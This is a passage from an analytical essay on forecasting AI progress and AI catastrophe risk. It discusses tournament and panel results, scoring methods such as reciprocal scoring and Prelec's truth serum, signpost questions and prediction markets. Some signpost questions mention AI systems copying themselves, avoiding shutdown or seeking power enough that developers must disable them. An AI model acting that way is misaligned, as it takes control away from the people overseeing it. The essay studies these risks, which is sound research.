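At least two things could explain why people who agreed about 2024 disagreed so much about 2100. In the interview, Karger suggests that the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people with very different expectations for the century could have sensible reasons to agree about the next two years. In their paper, Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be proved wrong. As support, they report that strong believers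 in AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The second finding suggests a bias, since it concerns something the researchers could check. But the first fits both explanations equally well, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024.

Forecasters with good records also disagree with each other. A commenter on the institute's summary notes that Samotsvety, a team that has done very well in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. The questions differ, since a takeover needn't kill that many people, but this difference probably doesn't explain a twelvefold gap.

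### What a newer panel expected

The institute now asks for forecasts much more often. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than the one minute per country allowed to the nuclear forecasters of 1988 and 1997.

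The fourth survey, in November and December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

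A reader pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question is also settled by the best score of any system, so one lucky run is enough. The experts' forecast was probably too low, but "five years early" overstates how well established the error is.

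In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task that a system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

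On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and covered most of the increase that experts had expected by December. The final answer will be the longest horizon reached by the end of the year, so it can't be lower than this unless METR revises its measurements.

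Experts also gave 2030 as the year by which the horizon had an even chance of reaching eight hours, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months is a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the median expert must have expected progress to slow down soon. The experts may still be right, but METR recorded a large jump just as they were expecting a slowdown.

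In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, but on this question they expected faster progress. They had also raised their estimates of AI's importance more over the previous nine months. LEAP participants predict how AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. One would hope to see this from people who update on evidence, but it doesn't show that the new numbers are right.

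The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar error in another of its studies. Most of the study's 46 biosecurity experts said AI wouldn't cross one critical threshold until 2030, but AI crossed it in early 2025.

These early comparisons need care because early results on a year's best score will contain too many underestimates, even if half of the forecasts eventually prove too high. If someone predicts a best score of 14% for 2026, a higher score in January immediately proves the forecast too low, but nobody can prove it too high until the year is over. The XPT questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY avoid this problem because they covered scores by June 2025, and that date has passed. The problem still affects the Mathematical Olympiad question. Participants predicted the year AI would win gold, so the question could resolve this early only if that happened sooner than most of them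 expected.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has so far. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than humans within a few years. They later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been slower than they forecast.

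The forecasters graded their own scenario, but the result went against them, so generous grading is unlikely to explain it. Slower progress than predicted delays later events by more. If progress ran at two-thirds of the predicted speed, an event the scenario placed two years away would take three years, and one placed six years away would take nine. The scenario describes one path without giving a probability for each step, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it or check its calibration.

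*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier once more. It also forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their original model for this forecast relied on METR's time horizons. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real programming, they could mislead the LEAP panel as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland, so agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks.

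AI has progressed faster than XPT participants predicted but more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. If someone had responded to the XPT results by shifting all AI forecasts earlier, the forecasts in *AI 2027* would have become less accurate.

Other records are harder to interpret. The forecasting site Metaculus responded to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance by analysing them. It reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, which is 17% better than always forecasting 50%. But if 30% of such questions had the answer "yes", somebody who always forecast 30% would score 0.21, almost the same. Metaculus says its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines and did better on questions about quantities than on yes-or-no questions.

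The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own past predictions. Of 59 from its 2018 to 2024 editions, it counted 31 (53%) as correct, 8 as partly correct and 20 as wrong. Of ten from the 2025 edition, two were correct, five partly correct and three wrong. The report objects to comparing the 53% with a coin flip, because most of its predictions were of unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. That's fair, and getting half of those right could be impressive, but it is hard to say how impressive without stated probabilities or another forecaster's answers to the same questions.

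### Capability and consequences

Nearly all the AI forecasts scored so far were about capability, meaning what AI systems can do on a test. People most want to rely on forecasts about AI's consequences: whether the economy will grow faster, whether humans will stay in control, and whether many people will die.

In the XPT, the two groups made fairly similar forecasts about capability, differing by 14 years on when advanced AI would arrive and by 12 years on when AI would write a bestselling book. But their probabilities differed by a factor of about ten for explosive growth and eight for extinction. Superforecasters thought advanced AI was as likely as not by 2060, yet in a survey at the end of the tournament they gave only a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070. They evidently believed that a very capable AI could exist for a decade without transforming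 the economy.

Participants who were less worried explained that they expected progress to slow, researchers to find ways to align AI with human values, and people to refuse to use dangerous systems or governments to stop them. The test results are evidence against the expected slowdown, but they provide almost no evidence about the other reasons.

According to the institute's summary, superforecasters more than quadrupled their 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of the AI experts' 3%, and the experts' figure didn't assume early arrival. Agreeing on fast progress therefore wouldn't have been enough on its own to bring the two groups' estimates together.

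In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. According to Karger, the worried group began at about a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.1%. Yet the two groups gave similar chances, 88% and 90% respectively, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The researchers looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might settle the argument, but the best one they found was expected to narrow the gap of 25 percentage points by only about one point.

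The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of disasters from AI over the next 1,000 years, compared with the worried group's 40%. Much of the disagreement between the groups was therefore about how long disaster would take to follow from powerful AI, a delay that scores on programming tests can't measure.

Capability is probably also easier to forecast than economic effects. New test scores come out every few months and often follow a trend, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes and extrapolate. Economic effects depend on how quickly companies adopt AI and what governments allow. Karger notes that economists still disagree about how much the internet contributed to growth over the past 30 years, although they have all the data. Forecasting AI's effect over the next 30 years is harder than measuring the internet's past effect.

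Even when an economic question resolves, we may not learn what effect AI had. LEAP asked what share of new recruits at the top 15 technology companies would have a year's experience or less. The share had fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7%, and the median expert expected it to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panelists thought AI would keep it low, while others pointed to general economic conditions. If it stays near 7%, both groups will have forecast accurately, even though at least one may have been wrong about the cause.

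LEAP now includes questions directly about AI's consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, smaller harms, losses from cybercrime and whether large economies will become less democratic. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Forecasts of cybercrime losses could resolve fairly soon, though with the same difficulty in establishing causes. Nobody will be able to score a life expectancy forecast that assumes rapid AI progress if that progress doesn't come.

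Some questions avoid the wait by asking what the panel itself will later believe. LEAP's main question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) asks for the chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that it exists. The median expert said 80%, with 2050 as the midpoint for when this would happen, if it does. It is easy to misreport a forecast of what other people will think as a forecast of what will happen. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noticed an error about such a question, and the institute revised the wording.

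### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Researchers can then compare each participant's accuracy on two-year and eight-year forecasts, on many of the same subjects. This would be a useful addition to the evidence on longer horizons, which comes mostly from political questions. The institute plans another comparison in 2050.

Several of the 2030 questions are about AI, covering the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research and development, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and the proportion of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work. The last two are the closest the XPT comes to testing forecasts of economic consequences in this decade. A large fall in the number of people working would be hard to explain without AI or a deep recession, though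 ageing populations could cause a small fall.

Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligent machines since the 1990s, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1. Either way, it will be one more result about the pace of AI progress, and it will depend on Bostrom's own idea of what AGI means.

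Later results will also cover global temperature, solar and wind power, hydrogen, carbon capture, international health emergencies and nuclear war. The climate questions should help show whether experts are generally too hopeful about their own technologies or were unlucky in 2024.

Outcomes by 2030 will probably add very little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of catastrophe itself. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01%. If none happens, that will favour their forecast over a forecast of 1% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 to 1.

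## What can be scored when the outcome cannot be?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to help people decide what to do about the risk, so researchers have looked for other things to score. Some ask forecasters to predict each other's forecasts, which an organiser can check straight away. Others look for events in the next few years that should change how likely people think extinction is.

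### Predicting the other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that the XPT later used for some of its prizes. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Everybody answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The organiser then pays each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other team's median.

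A forecaster who can't talk to the other team has to guess what careful people would conclude. The best way to do that may be to research the question and report the answer they reach.

Forecasters may also be able to win without doing any research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say 0, nobody gains by working harder, because a better answer would lose the prize. But suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, the others know that somebody does, and everyone expects it to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling too.

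A more general version of the argument assumes that forecasters care both about the truth and about the prize. If α is the weight a forecaster gives to the truth and π the weight she gives to the prize, her best forecast is

**Forecast = (α × her best estimate + π × the average she expects from others) / (α + π)**

If the others do independent, unbiased research and report it honestly, she expects their average to equal her own best estimate. That estimate is then her best answer under both terms, so she should report it.

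Forecasters have an incentive to be honest here only if α, their concern for the truth, is above zero. If they cared only about the prize, they could all add 100 million to their estimates, and nobody would gain by stopping. With even a little concern for the truth, each would want to add slightly less than the others, and the exaggeration would shrink until it disappeared.

### Two tests

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the first group, $100 prizes went to the forecasters closest to the actual outcomes. In the second, the prizes went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the control group, a lottery decided who won.

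The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | Error of central estimate | Error across the whole range | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prize for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
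| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

People who tried to match the superforecasters gave central estimates as accurate as those of people who tried to predict the outcomes. They were slightly less accurate when their high and low estimates were also scored. Both groups were more accurate than the lottery group, so the prize for matching superforecasters did encourage accuracy.

Trying to match the superforecasters didn't teach people to think like them. For new Covid-19 cases in India on 30 June, the median forecast was about 122,000 among people trying to match the superforecasters and 118,000 among those trying to match the outcome. The superforecasters forecast about 75,000. People who don't know how better forecasters reason seem to give their own best guess. The theory recommends this, but it doesn't correct their mistakes.

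The experiment also made the task easier than it would be for a question about 2100. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so participants were trying to predict the forecasts of people who had a reason to be accurate. When nobody can score the outcome, each of the two teams is only trying to predict the other's forecasts.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody can score such forecasts, because nobody will see the same country both with and without a mask mandate.

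Questions about a policy's effect are hard to word. A forecaster might expect more deaths if the government mandates masks, because governments are more likely to mandate them when an epidemic is bad. The organisers therefore told forecasters to assume that each policy began immediately and that nothing else changed.

The teams worked separately for two weeks and ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected the combination of a mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and free masks to save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the low rank they gave to banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest the mismatch may be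 because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

Two of the forecasts could be checked. The forecasters expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021 with no new policy. The United States reported nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Forecasters can underestimate an epidemic and still rank policies correctly, but their close agreement on the policies didn't mean they understood how the epidemic would develop.

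In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Reciprocal scoring gives people with unusual views a reason to hide them. A forecaster who has read an important article that the other team hasn't seen will score better by ignoring it.

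Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to reward honest answers even from people who think they are in the minority. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. The score, in its simplest form, is

**Score = ln(actual share giving your answer ÷ average predicted share) + Σ actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)**

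The average is a geometric mean, and the sum covers all possible answers. The term before the plus sign rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The term after it rewards accurate predictions of how other people answer, and reaches its maximum of zero when those predictions are perfect.

Suppose a survey asks many experts whether they think AI is more than 10% likely to cause human extinction by 2100. Before considering their own opinions, they all think that either 40% or 10% of experts would say yes, with equal probability. An expert who answers yes treats her answer as evidence about the others. She raises the probability of the 40% case to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, so she predicts that 34% will say yes. By the same reasoning, an expert who answers no predicts 22%.

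| | Score for saying yes | Score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| If 40% say yes | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| If 10% say yes | −0.83 | 0.16 |
| Expected by someone who believes yes | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Expected by someone who believes no | −0.33 | 0.02 |

(The table leaves out the score for predictions, which doesn't depend on which answer the expert gives.)

The expert who believes yes expects two-thirds of her colleagues to disagree, but she still scores better by answering yes. She expects yes to be more common than her colleagues predict, because many of them don't share her opinion and so underestimate how common it is. If the survey had rewarded the most common answer instead, she would have said no.

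Prelec's proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be, and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it. It also assumes enough respondents that one person's answer barely changes the share giving each answer. Even then, answering honestly is a respondent's best choice only if she expects the others to do the same. An expert who knows that her views are eccentric doesn't fit these assumptions, because she won't take her own opinion as a sign that others agree.

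### When everyone makes the same mistake

Neither method can detect an error that everyone shares. If both teams in a reciprocal tournament rely on the same flawed model, their medians will match and everyone will get paid. Prelec's method neither rewards nor penalizes a popular mistake as such. If 90% of experts hold a false belief and everyone predicts that 90% will, the false answer scores ln(0.9/0.9) = 0.

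Reciprocal scoring can also give too much influence to a well-known published number. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as the "Schelling point" of such a tournament, meaning the answer people settle on when they must coordinate without talking. Forecasters might find it easier to coordinate on a famous estimate, since they all know what it is.

If a forecaster considers a published estimate and her own research equally reliable, her honest forecast is halfway between them. But the other team has read the published estimate and hasn't seen her research. If everyone is in the same position and cares equally about the truth and the prize, then by the formula above, each gives their own research a weight of only 1/3. If they care nine times as much about the prize, the weight falls to 1/11. The forecasts then agree more closely but contain less independent information.

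Karger and colleagues admit that their method isn't "knave-proof" and suggest several protections. Organisers can keep team membership secret so that friends on different teams can't coordinate. They can deter laziness by having outside judges award prizes for good written explanations. Large teams that share what they find can reduce the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

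One proposed defence against shared bias is to recruit forecasters with strong records. A forecaster who trusts the other team to be accurate has no reason to adjust her answer for that team's biases. This defence is reasonable for questions like those in the forecasters' records, but for extinction by 2100 it assumes that short-range skill carries over to long-range questions, which is in doubt.

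The best answer also depends on which panel a forecaster is scored against. In the XPT, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Scoring people against either panel can't show which panel is right.

Forecasters can be scored on how accurately they predict what each side of a disagreement will say. Someone who does this well probably understands both arguments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends using these scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, and also applying them to judgements about which explanations are insightful and which questions are worth asking.

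### Signposts

A signpost is a nearer event whose outcome should change a forecast of a more distant one. Suppose a forecaster gives some catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, she will raise her forecast to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. Her numbers are consistent, because

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

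If the average had come to 15%, she would be expecting to become more worried, and should be more worried already.

Anyone can score her 20% forecast in 2030, but her 30% and 5% forecasts can't be scored until 2100, when only one of them will apply.

Suppose one camp gives the warning sign a 60% chance and another gives it 10%. If the sign appears, that favours the first camp by 6 to 1, and if it doesn't, that favours the second by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. What either result implies about 2100 depends on why the camps disagree.

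The two camps might agree about what the sign would mean. If both would forecast 30% with the sign and 5% without it, the first camp's overall forecast must be 20% and the second's 7.5%. They disagree only about whether the sign will appear, so they will agree by 2030.

But the second camp might be much more sceptical and give the catastrophe a 0.3% chance with the sign and 0.1% without it, or 0.12% overall. If the sign appears, the first camp goes from 20% to 30% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.3%. The first camp made the better forecast, yet the gap between the camps grows from about 20 percentage points to about 30. They disagree mostly about what would happen after the sign, and its appearance provides little evidence about that.

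### Finding the best questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find events that would indicate how likely AI is to cause human extinction before 2100. They defined extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their forecasts. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

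The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these forecasts, along with guesses at the answers worried experts would give, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts answered some of them.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by the "value of information", which measures how much the answer would change someone's forecast, allowing for how likely each answer is. They express it as a share of the person's uncertainty about extinction. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

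**Uncertainty = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)**

The forecaster who says 10% starts with an uncertainty of 0.325. Once she learns whether the warning sign has appeared, her uncertainty will average 0.2 × 0.611 + 0.8 × 0.199 = 0.281, a reduction of about 14%.

The real signposts removed less. These are some of the superforecasters' average ratings:

| Signpost | Deadline | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
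| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million | 2050 | 1.6% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites | 2030 | 0.3% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That is a big improvement over a very low baseline, since the superforecasters found the popular questions almost uninformative. The ratings also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong. With so few forecasters, one person's strong opinion could raise a question's ranking, as happened with the 2030 question about voting, travel and money.

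That question ranked first among the 2030 questions for both groups. A yes would multiply the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk, 0.25%, by about 13, but would only about double the experts' estimate of 17%. On whether AI would make it feasible to create pathogens capable of causing extinction, a yes would nearly double the superforecasters' estimate but slightly lower the experts'. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the difference may be noise.

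The public can now try the best questions too. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), people can forecast extinction from AI, each of four signposts, and extinction if a given signpost does or doesn't occur.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, mentioned in the previous section, was another search for signposts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 worried participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

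The sceptics and the worried participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. They suggested questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and forecast both the answers and how those answers would change their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The researchers could then calculate which questions would change those estimates most.

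One of the strongest questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The worried group said it would be less worried if years of progress produced no such finding. Questions about AI's short-term economic effects, and about many of its capabilities, were less useful.

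By the end, the median estimates of catastrophe were 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Even one of the best signpost questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The institute notes that a single question was unlikely to close much more, because people who expected one answer to bring their estimates together would already disagree less.

Participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much. Different expectations for 2030 don't explain most of the gap either. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among worried participants and 2450 among sceptics. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

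Some of these differences seem to come from broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, and put more trust in arguments with several steps. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that this trust may not come from temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen.

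The lack of agreement isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and the other 41% or so said it was complicated.

A list of signposts may also miss disagreements about how events are connected. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using an opponent's whole chain of steps but filling in one's own probabilities. If the answer is still far from the opponent's, comparing the two sets of probabilities shows which steps account for the gap. If the answers are close, the disagreement is probably about whether those are the right steps.

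### Why a market can't price extinction

Prediction markets don't need a panel of judges, because traders who are wrong lose money. But a contract that pays $1 if humans go extinct is worthless, since nobody would be left to collect. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and someone who thinks it is one in a million would both pay nothing for it, so the price wouldn't reflect their estimates.

The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humans survive until 2100, has the same problem. It pays in every future where anyone can collect, so its price mostly reflects interest rates. At 3% a year, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 11 cents in 2026.

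Extinction risk can also distort the prices of other contracts. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates this with a die and a contract that pays $1 for a four, five or six. The fair price is 50 cents. But a bettor who doesn't mind losing money when the die shows a one will pay up to 60 cents, because three of the five results that matter to her win. Similarly, suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI by 2040, and a one-in-five chance that it then kills everyone before the market pays out. Traders who ignore the futures in which they are dead will price a $1 contract on superintelligent AI by 2040 at 0.4/0.9, or about 44 cents, instead of 50.

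Two people can bet on extinction if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic might hand over $100 now and receive $150 in ten years if humanity survives. At 3% interest, $100 would grow to about $134, so the bet is fair if the chance of extinction is about 11% (1 − 134/150). For a 1% risk, the fair repayment would be about $135.70, only $1.36 more than on an ordinary loan, and doubts about whether the other person will repay could easily matter more than that.

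The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, which would be valuable in a disaster that some people could survive. According to *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses*, ideas like this mean that collecting the winnings isn't the main obstacle, especially as many disasters would leave survivors or take time to kill everyone. The price of a ticket would still depend on both how likely people thought the disaster was and how well they expected the refuge to work. Tickets wouldn't help to price a disaster that nobody could survive.

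The same essay raises the greater concern that people are irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct them. If the true risk of a disaster is 1% a year, a trader who treats it as zero will probably go a whole career without losing money from that error.

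## Whose judgement should count when no record can settle the matter?

In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. A government deciding what to do about advanced AI can't wait until then to learn whose forecast was right. Officials who are neither superforecasters nor AI experts have to decide how much to trust each figure.

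In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how people who can't judge a subject for themselves could have good reasons to trust one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

### What a layperson can check

Laypeople usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true, but they may notice when only one of two experts answers every objection. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that someone is a practised debater.

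Neither side has had this advantage in the arguments about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, sceptics and worried participants could both summarise their opponents' case, but hardly anyone changed their view. The written explanations from the XPT don't help a layperson much more. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that participants didn't use quantitative models, especially for what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Some speculated that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. An official can judge guesses like these about as well as an AI researcher can.

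Agreement among experts is only good evidence if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose that an expert has an 80% chance of believing a claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. One such expert's belief favours the claim by 2 to 1. A second expert's agreement multiplies this by

**P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is false)**

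A second expert who is equally good and works independently contributes another ratio of 2 to 1, making 4 to 1 in total. But a disciple who repeats 90% of what the first expert believes, whether or not it is true, contributes a ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even a hundred such disciples would add no evidence.

Many AI experts have read the same books and belong to the same movement, so a survey of a thousand of them contains far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Superforecasters also share habits, such as starting from base rates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

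Credentials show that established experts agreed a candidate met their standards. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how AI systems work. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict whether humans will lose control of an AI system, because the examiners had no record of predicting that either. The title of superforecaster is an unusually good credential because the Good Judgment Project awarded it for measured accuracy, but that accuracy was on short-range questions.

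Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI companies' staff have a financial interest in their products, but it could bias them either way, since they may want AI to seem powerful or safe. Companies that sell forecasts have interests too. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, and they acknowledge that imprecise language on its website added to confusion about how superforecasters compared with US intelligence analysts.

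A bias that most of a field shares is harder for outsiders to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they already believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who reinforce that belief. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments about extinction, and 900 of them put the risk at 0.1% while 100 put it at 10%. If half of the worried people and 1% of the others take jobs in the field, it will have 50 worried members and 9 unworried ones. A survey of the field would give a median of 10%, although the median among all 1,000 was 0.1%.

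This means we can't use the field's median to judge how persuasive the arguments are to people who examine them. The 50 could still be right, and some people may have joined because they understood the arguments better.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anybody there will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Laypeople can then also place some trust in the people this expert trains or recommends.

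Forecasts of AI test scores eventually become easy to check, but forecasts of human extinction don't. A proven forecaster can vouch for other people's skill, except on the kinds of question on which nobody has a proven record.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether assessing experts' reliability dependably gives laypeople better-justified beliefs, even in ordinary disputes. There is more reason for doubt about extinction from AI, because the best of the five kinds of evidence is missing and the other four don't clearly favour either group.

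### Generalists or specialists?

The best argument for trusting superforecasters is that they have shown they can turn mixed evidence into accurate probabilities. They begin with base rates, adjust for the details and change their minds when news arrives. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes research by Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most superforecasters also have careers that don't depend on whether AI turns out to be dangerous.

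The main worry is that these habits may not help when there is no good base rate and the forecaster doesn't understand the technology. People who expect little to change do well on most questions that close within a few months, so tournaments may also select for that expectation. A forecaster who holds it too strongly will underestimate a technology that changes a great deal. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests by more than the experts did.

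Domain experts can say more about how a disaster might happen, and that knowledge matters most when the past is a poor guide to the future. An AI researcher may know which safety methods are failing and whether larger systems are likely to fix them, just as the nuclear specialists of 1997 knew which countries had weapons programmes.

But no one's professional knowledge covers the whole question. Someone who understands how training shapes an AI system's behaviour may know little about how governments would respond to an accident or how hard it would be to kill everyone. The experts' judgement is also weakened by the selection described above. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger leaves open whether the gap exists because superforecasters don't know enough about the subject or because experts are biased towards high estimates.

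Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters if they had to choose, because earlier research found that domain experts forecast worse than trained forecasters. But that research mostly covered political questions, and on the XPT's first 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

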